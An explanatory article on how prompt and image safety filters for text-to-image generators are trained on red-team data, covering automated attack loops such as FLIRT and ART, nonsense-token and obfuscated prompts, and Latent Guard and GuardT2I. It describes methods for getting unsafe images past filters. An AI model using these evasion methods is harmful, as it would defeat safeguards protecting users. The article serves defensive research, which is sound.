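# Retraining prompt and image safety filters on red-team attack data

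## How image generators are filtered and how attack data reaches the filters

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 or Google's Nano Banana, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these generators on large collections of material from the internet, and *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that the generators also absorb the violent, sexual and hateful parts. A generator can therefore produce violent, sexual or hateful pictures on request, and occasionally without being asked. Such content is usually called NSFW, "not safe for work".

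Most services add guards, which are components that block or flag unsafe requests or images. A prompt filter checks the user's text, or the generator's internal encoding of it, before the image is generated. An image safety checker examines the finished image and withholds it if it is unsafe.

Prompt filters and image filters both make mistakes. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points, and since about 2023 researchers have automated much of this work for image generators. The prompts and pictures that get unsafe content past a filter are red-team data. Training the filter on this data may not be necessary, although it seems the natural fix. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) and *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) present two of the best-known prompt filters, both built without training on attack prompts.

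### From prompt to picture

*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a prompt describing a woman standing on a beach, facing the sea. Adding one adjective turns the prompt into a request for nudity.

The prompt filter runs first. The simplest kind searches the text for words on a forbidden list. Midjourney, a commercial generator, blocks prompts this way, according to Liu and colleagues. The search takes very little computation, and it stops the beach prompt if the adjective is on the list, but a synonym gets through. A text classifier does better because it scores the sentence as a whole. A large language model does better still on rephrased requests, but it is slower. The one that Liu and colleagues tested has seven billion parameters and needed 0.38 seconds per prompt. When Wang and colleagues timed several filters, OpenAI's moderation service took 1,288 milliseconds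 per query, Microsoft's 923, Amazon's 286 and Alibaba's 99, while two small open-source classifiers took 9 and 25. The commercial services run on their providers' servers, so some of that time is probably network delay.

None of these filters accounts for how a particular generator will interpret the words. They work on the text as a reader would see it, which differs from what the generator works on.

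That something is the output of the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that steers the picture. Some guards sit here. Latent Guard compares the embedding with a list of forbidden concepts, GuardT2I translates it back into words, and AEIOU reads the encoder's intermediate states. Since the encoder has to run anyway, the extra cost can be very small. Wang and colleagues put AEIOU at 0.64 milliseconds per query with the smallest encoder they tried, and Liu and colleagues put theirs at about one. (In the timings by Wang and colleagues, Latent Guard needs 168 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues counted only the layer that they add to the encoder, so speed claims in this field need some care.)

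A guard at this stage can catch a nonsense string that the encoder places near an unsafe request. But it can miss a single unsafe word, because the encoder blends every word of the prompt into one summary. Wang and colleagues found that the summaries of the two beach sentences can be close together when the harmless words outweigh the unsafe one. They also had to fit their guard, AEIOU, separately to each of three encoders.

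Next, the diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges that fits the embedding. On Stable Diffusion this takes seconds, far longer than most prompt checks. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, one prompt can give many different pictures, and a prompt filter cannot predict which of them the user will get. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fed Stable Diffusion 255 ordinary photo captions and generated five pictures for each. For 16 captions, at least one picture set off an unsafe-image detector. The detectors were oversensitive, and some of those alarms were surely false, but the example shows why a harmless prompt can still produce an unsafe picture. A few researchers have tried detecting unsafe content during generation. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports that its detector of this kind beat the filters it was compared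 with on both plain and adversarial prompts.

The image safety checker examines the finished picture, so if the beach scene comes out nude, the checker can catch it regardless of the prompt's wording. What it catches depends on what its makers designed it to detect. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes three common tools. The checker that comes with Stable Diffusion flags any picture close to one of 17 preset concepts, NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and Q16 covers a wider range that includes violence and hate. A service that relied on NudeNet alone would let violent images through. Most checkers also ignore the prompt, although Bavalatti and colleagues list classifiers that judge the prompt and picture together. Because a checker needs a finished picture, the service has already used the computing time to generate an image before the checker can block it.

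Large commercial services combine several layers of safeguards. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 as combining prompt classifiers, output moderation, and a generator trained by its developers to avoid prohibited content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a safety stack with the same foundations as the previous version's, plus added safeguards. An unsafe image that reaches the user has passed every layer, so that one case can supply a training example for the prompt filter and another for the image checker.

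### How a red-teaming program searches

Automated red teaming runs in a loop. A language model writes a prompt, the generator produces an image from it, a judge model scores the image, and the score guides the next prompt. The attacker doesn't need access to the generator's internals.

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) built an early automated attack, *FLIRT*, at Amazon. They used GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, as the attacker without retraining it. They gave it a few example prompts written by people and asked for another. Stable Diffusion generated an image from the new prompt, and two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, scored the image for unsafe content. In the most successful variant, a new prompt replaced the lowest-scoring example whenever it scored higher, so the examples improved over time. Over 1,000 rounds, 85% of the prompts produced an image that at least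 one classifier flagged as unsafe, compared with 34% for an older method that did not keep improving its examples. With Stable Diffusion's own image checker switched on, FLIRT still reached 86% from one set of starting examples.

Many of those prompts were crude, and an ordinary text filter would have stopped them. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore changed the score to reward prompts that a toxicity classifier rated as harmless. On Stable Diffusion, the share of toxic prompts dropped from 83% to 7%, and the success rate dropped from 93% to 54%. The second batch is far more useful than the first for repairing a prompt filter, because it consists largely of prompts that a filter of that type would have passed.

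ART (2024), another early method, searches from the start for harmless prompts that produce unsafe pictures, because Li and colleagues were worried about ordinary users getting such pictures by accident. A guide model that can interpret images looks at the latest picture and writes advice on how to bring it closer to a harmful theme. A writer model then revises the prompt. After the last round, judge models check the results. A prompt counts as a success only if four text detectors pass it and at least one of six image detectors flags at least one of its five pictures. The success rate was 56% against Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% against version 2.1 and 63% against the larger XL. Each round took about 20 seconds, including image generation, so a few thousand rounds fit into a day.

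Checking five pictures with six detectors makes it easy for an attack to count as a success. Newer work has the same problem. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) pairs a prompt-writing agent with a judge that keeps a record of what worked earlier in the search. This method beat both FLIRT and ART in most tests. It also stayed ahead when three human raters reviewed samples, but the raters confirmed far fewer successes than the automatic judges had counted.

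Several kinds of prompts are difficult for guards to classify. An obfuscated prompt hides an unsafe request in ordinary language. A nonsense-token prompt looks meaningless to a person, but the text encoder maps it close to an unsafe request. A multilingual prompt uses a language other than the main one in the guard's training data. A code-mixed prompt combines words from two or more languages. A dialectal prompt uses a regional or social variety of a language, with vocabulary or grammar that the standard form lacks. People who write dialectal and code-mixed prompts usually aren't trying to deceive anyone, so it is a problem if a guard starts to treat their way of writing as a warning sign.

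### From a find to an updated guard

A successful attack is raw material. Before it can improve a guard, somebody has to decide what it is an example of.

Labelling the attack images is difficult because the judge that guided the search does not label them reliably. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 generated pictures by hand and compared several automatic judges with those labels. On pictures from DALL·E 3, about two thirds of NudeNet's nudity flags were correct, but it found only 8% of the explicit pictures. InternVL2, a model that handles both images and text, found 79%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from detailed written criteria, performed best. It found 70% of the explicit pictures, though about a third of its flags were wrong.

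Human annotators also disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators in that study reached 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, hate, self-harm and suicide. Annotators' backgrounds also affect the labels. Li and colleagues note that mostly North Americans labelled the training pictures for Q16, while three researchers from Asia labelled those for two of the other detectors in ART. The search for attacks can still work when some labels are wrong. When Mehrabi and colleagues flipped a fifth of their judges' verdicts at random, FLIRT still succeeded 78% of the time. Wrong labels do more harm to a guard trained on the results, because they become part of its training data.

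The next step is to remove near-duplicates, because a search tends to repeat what works. Against one safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, FLIRT succeeded with 91% of its prompts, but only 31% of them were unique. Near-duplicates make one trick look like hundreds, and if they are split between the training and test data, the test measures memorization. Mehrabi and colleagues compared prompts by the similarity of their sentence embeddings to make the search more varied, and the same comparison can be used to remove near-duplicates from a finished collection.

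There may be little attack data left. Bavalatti and colleagues gathered eight public collections containing 119,561 prompts in total. Two collections that did not come from attacks make up 85% of these prompts. The three that came from automated attacks (P4D, MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt) contribute 5,479 prompts, less than 5%.

The developers then add harmless prompts to the training data. A guard trained only on attacks isn't taught to tell them apart from safe prompts, and it may flag prompts based on an incidental feature, such as odd spelling or the word "woman". The most useful additions are matched safe prompts, which differ from unsafe ones only in the unsafe part, as the plain beach sentence differs from its altered version. When Liu and colleagues left safe prompts out of training, their guard's performance on reworded and adversarial prompts fell most of the way to chance.

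The developers then retrain the guard and reset its threshold, the score above which it blocks. Retraining shifts the scores, so the old threshold may block far more or far less than before. Wang and colleagues pick the threshold with the best F1 score on the training data. F1 is a single number that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

The developers then test the retrained guard. The most important test uses held-out attacks, which are attack methods whose prompts were not in the training data. A guard trained on one attack program's output will usually recognise more of that output, but the developers need to know whether it also recognises the output of a different program. Finally, they attack the updated guard again, preferably with an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows how the guard works, and send the new attacks they find back to the labelling stage.

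Some repairs don't need the whole procedure. Editing a word or concept list takes minutes, and with Latent Guard the change needs no retraining, but somebody must first think of the concept. Moving the threshold needs no new examples either, and it can be effective. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two attack programs against an open generator with a lenient moderation threshold of 0.85, and 8% and 13% of their pictures succeeded. When they changed only the threshold, lowering it to 0.05, both success rates fell to zero. Programs trained directly against the strict threshold also had no successes. A strict threshold therefore leaves the red team with hardly any successful attacks to use for retraining.

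Retraining a classifier is the option that can teach a guard a pattern nobody has described, but it needs the most data. When data are scarce, developers can reweight the examples, telling the training procedure to count some of them many times over. Wang and colleagues added just 25 successful attack prompts to AEIOU's training set and gave each a weight of 50, so together they counted as much as 1,250 ordinary prompts. But 25 prompts from one attack may represent that attack very well and other attacks hardly at all.

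### Counting the cost of an update

Two rates describe a guard's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe inputs it catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the guard's threshold. It is the probability that the guard scores a random unsafe input above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A guard can rank prompts fairly well and still miss most of the unsafe ones if its threshold is set too high. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service had an AUROC of 86% on their collection but caught only 30% of the unsafe prompts, while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the harmless ones. With a threshold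 that raised the false positive rate to 1%, it would have caught 50%.

A guard with a high AUROC can still miss most unsafe inputs when its threshold is set to block few harmless ones. GuardT2I's AUROC was 92%, higher than that of OpenAI's service, but at an FPR of 1% it caught only 35% of unsafe inputs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no company would use. Many studies therefore fix either the TPR or the FPR and report the other. "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of harmless inputs a guard blocks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe ones, so lower is better.

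Even a low false positive rate blocks many safe prompts when most prompts are safe. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and retraining its guard on attack data raises the true positive rate from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 5% to 7%. The guard would then catch 30 more unsafe prompts but block 1,980 more safe ones.

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
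|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught | 950 | 980 | +30 |
| Unsafe prompts missed | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4,950 | 6,930 | +1,980 |
| Harmless share of all blocked prompts | 84% | 88% | +4 points |

The update eliminated more than half of the misses, but it also blocks 66 more harmless prompts for every additional unsafe one. Whether that tradeoff is justified depends on what the filter was missing before. Most people would readily accept it to block sexual images of children, but they might not accept it to block mild gore in a fantasy illustration. The 1,980 extra refusals may also affect some people more than others, such as those who write in a dialect that resembles the new training examples.

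None of this shows up in a test set where unsafe prompts are common. If half of the 100,000 prompts were unsafe, the guard before retraining would block 47,500 of them and only 2,500 harmless ones, so 95% of its refusals would be correct. Unsafe prompts are also common in research collections. Wang and colleagues' collection has some 35,000 prompts, of which about 25,000 are harmless, so unsafe prompts are more than 25 times as common as in the example above. A threshold that gives the best F1 score on such a mixture will tend to block too many harmless prompts on a service where one prompt in a hundred is unsafe, and a developer who adopts a published guard would need to reset the threshold on real traffic.

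## Latent Guard: checking prompts against a list of forbidden concepts

Liu and colleagues wanted a guard that recognises synonyms, as a trained classifier does, but is as easy to update as a word list. Somebody has to collect examples and retrain a classifier before it can block something new, such as the name of a newly elected president. Latent Guard instead checks the text encoder's output for concepts on a list, such as "murder".

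### How the guard compares a prompt with a concept

Latent Guard uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Several versions of Stable Diffusion use the same encoder. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a list of numbers for each token. Liu and colleagues left the encoder's 63 million parameters unchanged and trained a small layer of 1.3 million parameters on top of it.

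Each check involves the prompt and one concept from the list. The encoder processes both, and the added layer then applies cross-attention, a standard operation that weights the parts of one text by their relevance to another. The layer turns the concept's tokens into "queries" (Q) and the prompt's tokens into "keys" (K) and "values" (V). Multiplying queries by keys gives each prompt token a relevance score. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values:

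weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = weights × V

Here d is the length of each query and key, 128 in the final version. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing too large. Sixteen of these operations run in parallel, each with its own trained parameters, and a last step merges their outputs into a single embedding of the prompt.

When the guard checks the altered beach prompt for the concept "nudity", it should give most of the weight to the added adjective and little to the beach or the sea. This addresses the weakness of the encoder's own summary, in which many harmless words can outweigh an unsafe one. The prompt therefore gets a different embedding for each concept on the list. A concept's embedding does not depend on the prompt, so a service can compute it once and store it.

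The guard then measures the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If the distance to any listed concept is below a threshold, the guard blocks the prompt.

Suppose a service forbids pictures of storms and bicycles and sets the threshold at 0.40. With invented distances, the check might go like this:

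| Prompt | Distance to "storm" | Distance to "bicycle" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sailor watches a storm from the pier | 0.12 | 0.85 | Block |
| A sailor watches a gale from the pier | 0.27 | 0.83 | Block |
| A sailor watches a sunset from the pier | 0.71 | 0.88 | Pass |
| A sailor flies a kite from the pier | 0.66 | 0.80 | Pass |

The guard blocks a prompt containing "gale", even though the word is not on the list, because the encoder gives it numbers similar to those for "storm". A filter that only matched listed words would have let the prompt through.

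### Training by contrast

Liu and colleagues trained the added layer to produce such distances using contrastive learning, which pulls together embeddings that belong together and pushes the others apart. Each training example consists of a concept, an unsafe prompt that contains it, and a safe rewrite of that prompt.

The concept's embedding is the anchor that prompts are compared against. Training pulls the unsafe prompt containing the concept, called the positive, towards the anchor and pushes every other prompt in the batch away. These other prompts, called negatives, are the safe rewrite of the same prompt, unsafe prompts about other concepts, and the safe rewrites of those. With 64 examples in a batch, each anchor has one positive and 127 negatives. No concept may appear twice in a batch, because a second prompt about murder would count as a negative for "murder".

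In its usual form, the loss for one anchor is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity (1 minus the distance) between the anchor and the positive, s⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and a negative, and the sum runs over all negatives. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest negatives.

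Suppose that partway through training, "storm" has a similarity of 0.8 to the storm prompt, 0.6 to the sunset prompt and 0.1 to a prompt about a bicycle, and that τ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3, so the loss is −log(2,981/3,387), or about 0.13. The sunset prompt accounts for more than 99% of the negatives' contribution because the bicycle prompt is already far from "storm". Training on this example therefore consists almost entirely of separating "storm" from "sunset" in otherwise identical sentences.

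Training took about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so computing time is no obstacle to retraining a guard like this frequently. The main difficulty is getting suitable examples.

### The CoPro dataset

Liu and colleagues knew of no public collection that linked unsafe prompts to concepts, so they generated one with the open language model Mixtral 8x7B and called it CoPro (for "Concepts and Prompts"). The model listed harmful concepts, wrote short captions containing the exact word for each concept, and then rewrote each caption to make it safe. CoPro has 226,104 prompts covering 723 concepts. They used 578 of the concepts for training and held out the other 145 to test the guard on concepts it had not been trained on. The training set, less than a third of the collection, has 32,528 unsafe prompts and an equal number of safe rewrites.

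The unsafe test prompts come in three versions. Explicit prompts contain the listed word. In synonym prompts, a language model replaced that word with a synonym. In adversarial prompts, an automated search replaced it with a nonsense string chosen so that the encoder places the whole prompt close to the original. The safe prompts use ordinary language in all three tests. The layer was trained only on explicit prompts.

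Because a language model wrote the data, some labels are doubtful. Chien, Wong and Anantarangsi examined them for *Latent Guard++*, a course project at Carnegie Mellon University. CoPro labels a prompt about historical guns in a museum as unsafe, and another about the international community condemning genocide. It also labels every prompt containing "hip-hopper" as unsafe, which they describe as discrimination against African American culture. The guard most often missed prompts for concepts including "liberal", "muscular" and "yellow".

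Many of CoPro's "unsafe" prompts probably produce harmless images. When Liu and colleagues ran its explicit unsafe prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 23% of the resulting images, compared with 47% for Unsafe Diffusion, an older collection of prompts written by people. Liu and colleagues note that the two detectors are less reliable on synthetic images.

The safe rewrites are also less closely matched than the storm and sunset sentences. The instructions asked Mixtral for a "very positive statement" that could contradict the original. A pair can therefore differ in mood as well as in the forbidden concept, and the guard may have learned to treat a gloomy mood as a sign that a prompt is unsafe. That would fit some of the errors Chien and colleagues found. In one, the guard confidently blocked a prompt that CoPro labels as safe, about teenagers with intimidating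 body language in a park.

### Accuracy against four other filters

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four alternatives. The first was a word blacklist. The second and third, CLIPScore and BERTScore, use existing language encoders, without further training, to measure how similar a prompt is to a concept. The fourth was WizardLM, a language model instructed to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of correct decisions. Half of the test prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score 50%.

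| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | Explicit, held-out concepts | Synonym, held-out concepts | Adversarial, held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 80.5 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| CLIPScore | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
| BERTScore | 63.2 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 73.9 | 59.4 | 51.2 |
| Language model | 74.7 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
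| Latent Guard | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

The blacklist did best on explicit prompts with held-out concepts, which contain the forbidden word, but dropped to chance when a synonym replaced that word, while Latent Guard lost only about four points. On the trained concepts, Latent Guard's AUROC was 98.5% for explicit prompts, 91.4% for synonyms and 90.8% for adversarial prompts. CLIPScore and BERTScore were at or near chance on the adversarial prompts. CLIPScore uses the same family of encoder as Latent Guard, so the improvement comes from the trained layer.

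The language model scored higher than Latent Guard on both adversarial sets, 86.7% against 82.9% and 86.2% against 81.9%. It also did much better on these prompts than on explicit ones, even though explicit prompts are easier to understand. This is likely because nonsense strings occur only in the unsafe half of the test, so a filter that flags gibberish scores higher without recognising what the strings stand for. When Chien and colleagues ran a language model on the same kinds of prompts, it caught only about 30% of the unsafe ones, whether explicit, synonym or adversarial. A language model's score as a filter evidently depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

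Liu and colleagues also tested the filters on two outside collections, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts from real users with harmless photo captions. Latent Guard was the most accurate of the five filters on both, at 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% on I2P++. But Liu and colleagues had tuned the threshold separately on each collection, which a service facing unknown prompts cannot do. With one fixed threshold, Chien and colleagues measured accuracies of 72.3% and 57.4%, and Latent Guard let through only a quarter of the safe prompts. Their class figures imply that about 65% of the prompts in their copy of Unsafe Diffusion are unsafe, so blocking every prompt would have been about 65% accurate on that collection.

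Raising the threshold on the guard's similarity score makes it miss more unsafe prompts. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used a default value about twice as high. In Standard American English, the guard then blocked under 4% of harmless prompts but caught only 37% of unsafe ones. It caught a larger share of unsafe prompts in four of the five dialects they tested.

Liu and colleagues also used NudeNet and Q16 to count unsafe images generated from Unsafe Diffusion's prompts. These classifiers flagged 47.1% of the images without a filter and 2.9% with Latent Guard. However, the test replaced the image for every blocked prompt with a blank one, so blocking too much improves the score, and a filter that blocked every prompt would reach zero.

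### How far the adversarial result reaches

Latent Guard reaches an AUROC of 90.8% on attack prompts without training on any, largely because of how the attack works. The attack searches for a nonsense string that the encoder maps close to the original request, so that the generator draws what was originally requested. Latent Guard takes its input from the same encoder, so the better the attack succeeds, the more its prompts' encodings resemble those of the explicit prompts the guard was trained on. This makes the result weaker evidence that a guard can do without attack data.

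This is an advantage over filters that only read the text, and it should carry over to other attacks of the same type. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three more attack methods that also search through CLIP's embeddings. Accuracy was 87.0% on Ring-A-Bell, 80.6% on SneakyPrompt and 80.1% on P4D. An obfuscated prompt, however, may describe a scene that is unsafe when drawn without being close to any concept on the list, and CoPro's adversarial set contains no such prompts.

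Latent Guard's results vary more outside CoPro. Wang and colleagues found that it caught 78% of the prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the method behind CoPro's adversarial set, but only 24% of those from SneakyPrompt. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports 80% and 18% on its own versions of the two attacks.

Liu and colleagues trained Latent Guard's layer without attack data, but they tuned its threshold on CoPro's validation sets, which include adversarial prompts. Attack data may therefore have influenced which prompts the guard blocks. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is the safer number to rely on here.

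Changing the encoder weakened Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues trained a second version on OpenCLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On the trained concepts, accuracy fell by 2.5 points for explicit prompts, but from 82.9% to 70.2% for adversarial prompts. They attribute the loss to OpenCLIP's different training data. A company that switches generators would have to retrain the layer and repeat the attack tests.

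None of these tests used an adaptive attack, in which an attacker searches for a string that makes the generator produce the unsafe content but lies far from every listed concept in the guard's embedding space. Liu and colleagues released the guard's weights in September 2024 and warn that attackers could use them to find such strings. They advise companies to train their own version on newly generated prompts instead of deploying the public one.

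### What the safe prompts contribute

The most useful result for anyone retraining a guard comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure how much it contributes. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the guard with a simpler layer in place of cross-attention and another without safe prompts. The table shows each version's AUROC in percent.

| Version | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | Explicit, held-out concepts | Synonym, held-out concepts | Adversarial, held-out concepts |
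|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guard | 98.5 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 94.4 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| No cross-attention | 97.5 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 94.7 | 89.6 | 86.6 |
| No safe prompts | 92.2 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 81.3 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

Without safe prompts, the AUROC on adversarial prompts falls from 90.8% to 58.7%, not far above chance. On explicit prompts it falls only to 92.2%. A developer who tested the weakened guard only on prompts containing the listed words could easily miss that it had become nearly useless against adversarial ones.

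The loss function may explain this. If every negative is an unsafe prompt about some other concept, the guard learns to tell forbidden concepts apart but isn't trained to separate harmless prompts from the list. An exact match with a listed word still stands out, but a synonym or a nonsense string gives a weaker match, and harmless prompts may match the list just as closely.

When Liu and colleagues cut the number of unsafe training concepts from 578 to 75, the AUROC on adversarial prompts fell by about five points, to 85.4%, compared with a drop of 32 points when they removed the safe prompts.

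The experiment removed all the safe prompts together, both the matched rewrites and those belonging to other concepts, so it doesn't show how well a guard would do if its only safe examples were ordinary, unmatched captions. Matched prompts would probably help more, since distant negatives hardly affect the loss, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

This suggests pairing each new attack prompt with a harmless counterpart before retraining. An obfuscated prompt can be rewritten like any other sentence. A nonsense-token prompt is harder to pair, because deleting the nonsense leaves a clean sentence, and a guard trained on such pairs could learn to block anything unreadable. A better counterpart might be a different nonsense string that the encoder places near a harmless request, but CoPro has no such examples.

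### Updating the guard by editing its list

A developer can add a concept without changing any parameters by running the word through the encoder and the trained layer and storing the resulting embedding. The guard then also compares every later prompt with that embedding. If the service in the example decides to forbid kites, it adds "kite" to the list. The kite prompt might have a distance of 0.10 to the new entry, and the guard would block it from then on. To remove a concept, the developer deletes its embedding.

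CoPro's 145 held-out concepts test how well the guard handles concepts it wasn't trained on, since it encountered them only as list entries at test time. Its AUROC on explicit prompts was 94.4%, about four points lower than for trained concepts, and was practically the same on synonym and adversarial prompts. The gap was larger with a fixed threshold. In tests by Chien and colleagues, the guard caught 99% of explicit unsafe prompts about trained concepts and 83% of those about held-out ones, compared with 91% and 73% for adversarial prompts. Part of the drop may come from the shorter list used in the held-out tests, because a prompt has fewer entries to match. The guard also blocked fewer safe prompts in those tests.

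A longer list blocks more harmless prompts. If each concept wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10,000, and the errors were independent, a list of 578 concepts would block 5.6% of harmless prompts, and a list twice as long would block 10.9%. Real errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a team that adds a concept after every incident should keep measuring the false positive rate. Checking also takes longer, but when Liu and colleagues timed lists of up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest configuration took about 35 milliseconds.

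To test how much the guard depends on its concept list, Liu and colleagues deleted concepts at random and measured accuracy on the two outside collections.

| Share of the list kept | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 |
| 25% | 56.0 | 59.6 |
| 10% | 54.8 | 56.1 |

On Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy fell 19 points when half of the list was removed. On CoPro's own explicit prompts about trained concepts, it fell only from 86.8% to 81.0% with a tenth of the list. Many of CoPro's concepts overlap, so a prompt about a deleted entry can often match a related one that remains. This overlap helps less with prompts from other sources, and real users' prompts would probably be more like those. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no list will cover everything and leave each service to write its own.

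Latent Guard was more accurate than an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier that Liu and colleagues trained without the concept list, using the same architecture and data. The classifier scored 73.7% on Unsafe Diffusion and 65.4% on I2P++, about five points below Latent Guard on each. In a separate test, the concept closest to an unsafe prompt was the correct one 93% of the time, so someone reading a log of blocked requests could usually tell which entry on the list was responsible.

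If red teaming finds a prompt that Latent Guard missed because its concept was not on the list, adding the concept may be enough. If the concept was listed but the prompt expressed it in a form too far from the entry in the latent space, the developer can relax the distance threshold and accept more false alarms, add a closer phrase to the list, or retrain the layer on prompts of that form.

### Later work on Latent Guard

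Several of the same researchers used the matched prompts to train the image generator itself to avoid unsafe content (*AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They rebuilt CoPro as CoProV2, which has 23,690 prompts with pictures. When a prompt is unsafe, training rewards the generator for drawing the picture paired with the safe rewrite. Detectors flagged 43% of the images from CoProV2's unsafe prompts, nearly twice the rate for CoPro, so the new prompts are closer to requests that actually cause harm. *SPOT* (2026) still uses CoProV2 as a test set.

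*InGuard* (2026) extends this encoder-based approach to newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. A small classifier scores the prompt's embedding, another component weakens the embedding directions that correspond to toxic concepts, and a detector inspects the partly generated image.

The most direct extension is *Latent Guard++*, in which Chien and colleagues added a language model to the original guard. In one version, the language model assesses every prompt first, and its assessment determines how strict Latent Guard's threshold is. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.2% on Unsafe Diffusion and from 57.4% to 71.3% on I2P++. But this version loses the guard's speed advantage, and the language model alone was just as accurate on Unsafe Diffusion, at 82.4%.

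Their other version consults the language model only when Latent Guard's score is close to the threshold. With a wide margin, accuracy on explicit prompts about trained concepts rose from 86.8% to 93.9%, but accuracy on adversarial prompts fell from 82.9% to 73.8%. Chien and colleagues attribute the fall to Latent Guard having been trained on adversarial examples when the language model had not, but neither was trained on adversarial examples from Liu and colleagues' attack set. A better explanation is that a nonsense string means nothing to a language model reading the text, while the encoder still places it near the forbidden concept.

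Nobody appears to have published a version of Latent Guard retrained on attack prompts, although a training run takes half an hour. It is therefore unknown whether training on a few hundred SneakyPrompt examples, each with a harmless counterpart, would raise the guard's low catch rate on that attack, or how it would affect false alarms.

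## GuardT2I: translating the encoded prompt back into words

Latent Guard can only match a prompt to concepts already on its list. GuardT2I, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, starts from the same kind of encoder output but translates it into an English sentence. It then searches that sentence for forbidden words and compares it with the user's prompt. The two texts should nearly match for an ordinary prompt but differ completely for a nonsense-token prompt, because the typed text is gibberish and the translation describes a picture.

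Yang and colleagues trained the translator on 10 million ordinary captions and no attack prompts. If a guard can work without attack data, this design has a good chance of showing it.

### Why nonsense can carry a meaning

Nonsense words can produce recognisable pictures even when nobody is attacking the generator. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) describes this in DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI image generator that was bad at drawing text. When a prompt asked for a picture of the word "airplane", the picture often contained gibberish, and using that gibberish as a prompt frequently produced airplanes. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to mean birds, and asking for a cartoon of it produced cartoon birds. Another string produced insects, but only some of the time.

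Many of an encoder's tokens are only pieces of words, and *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) reports that generators learn robust associations between such pieces and visual concepts. A made-up word that combines pieces of real words can therefore produce a picture of what the pieces refer to. Only some of these made-up words worked on several generators.

The encoder also cannot reject a string. For any prompt, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 returns a table of 77 rows, one for each token position, with 768 numbers in each, and the diffusion model uses that table to generate the image. Training on pictures and captions did not specifically train the encoder to produce a neutral output for gibberish. There are also far more possible token strings than sensible sentences, so an automated search has many unreadable candidates to try.

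In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined where a prompt's meaning is concentrated in this table. The encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt. In every prompt they checked, from one collection of photo captions and one of attack prompts, this marker drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. Its row works as a summary of the whole prompt, even when a person can't read the prompt.

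They also measured how far apart the summaries of different kinds of prompts are, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. Harmless captions were 0.50 from reworded unsafe prompts and 0.99 from MMA-Diffusion's nonsense-token prompts. The embedding of a nonsense-token prompt probably contains traces of the prompt's odd form as well as the meaning that the generator draws.

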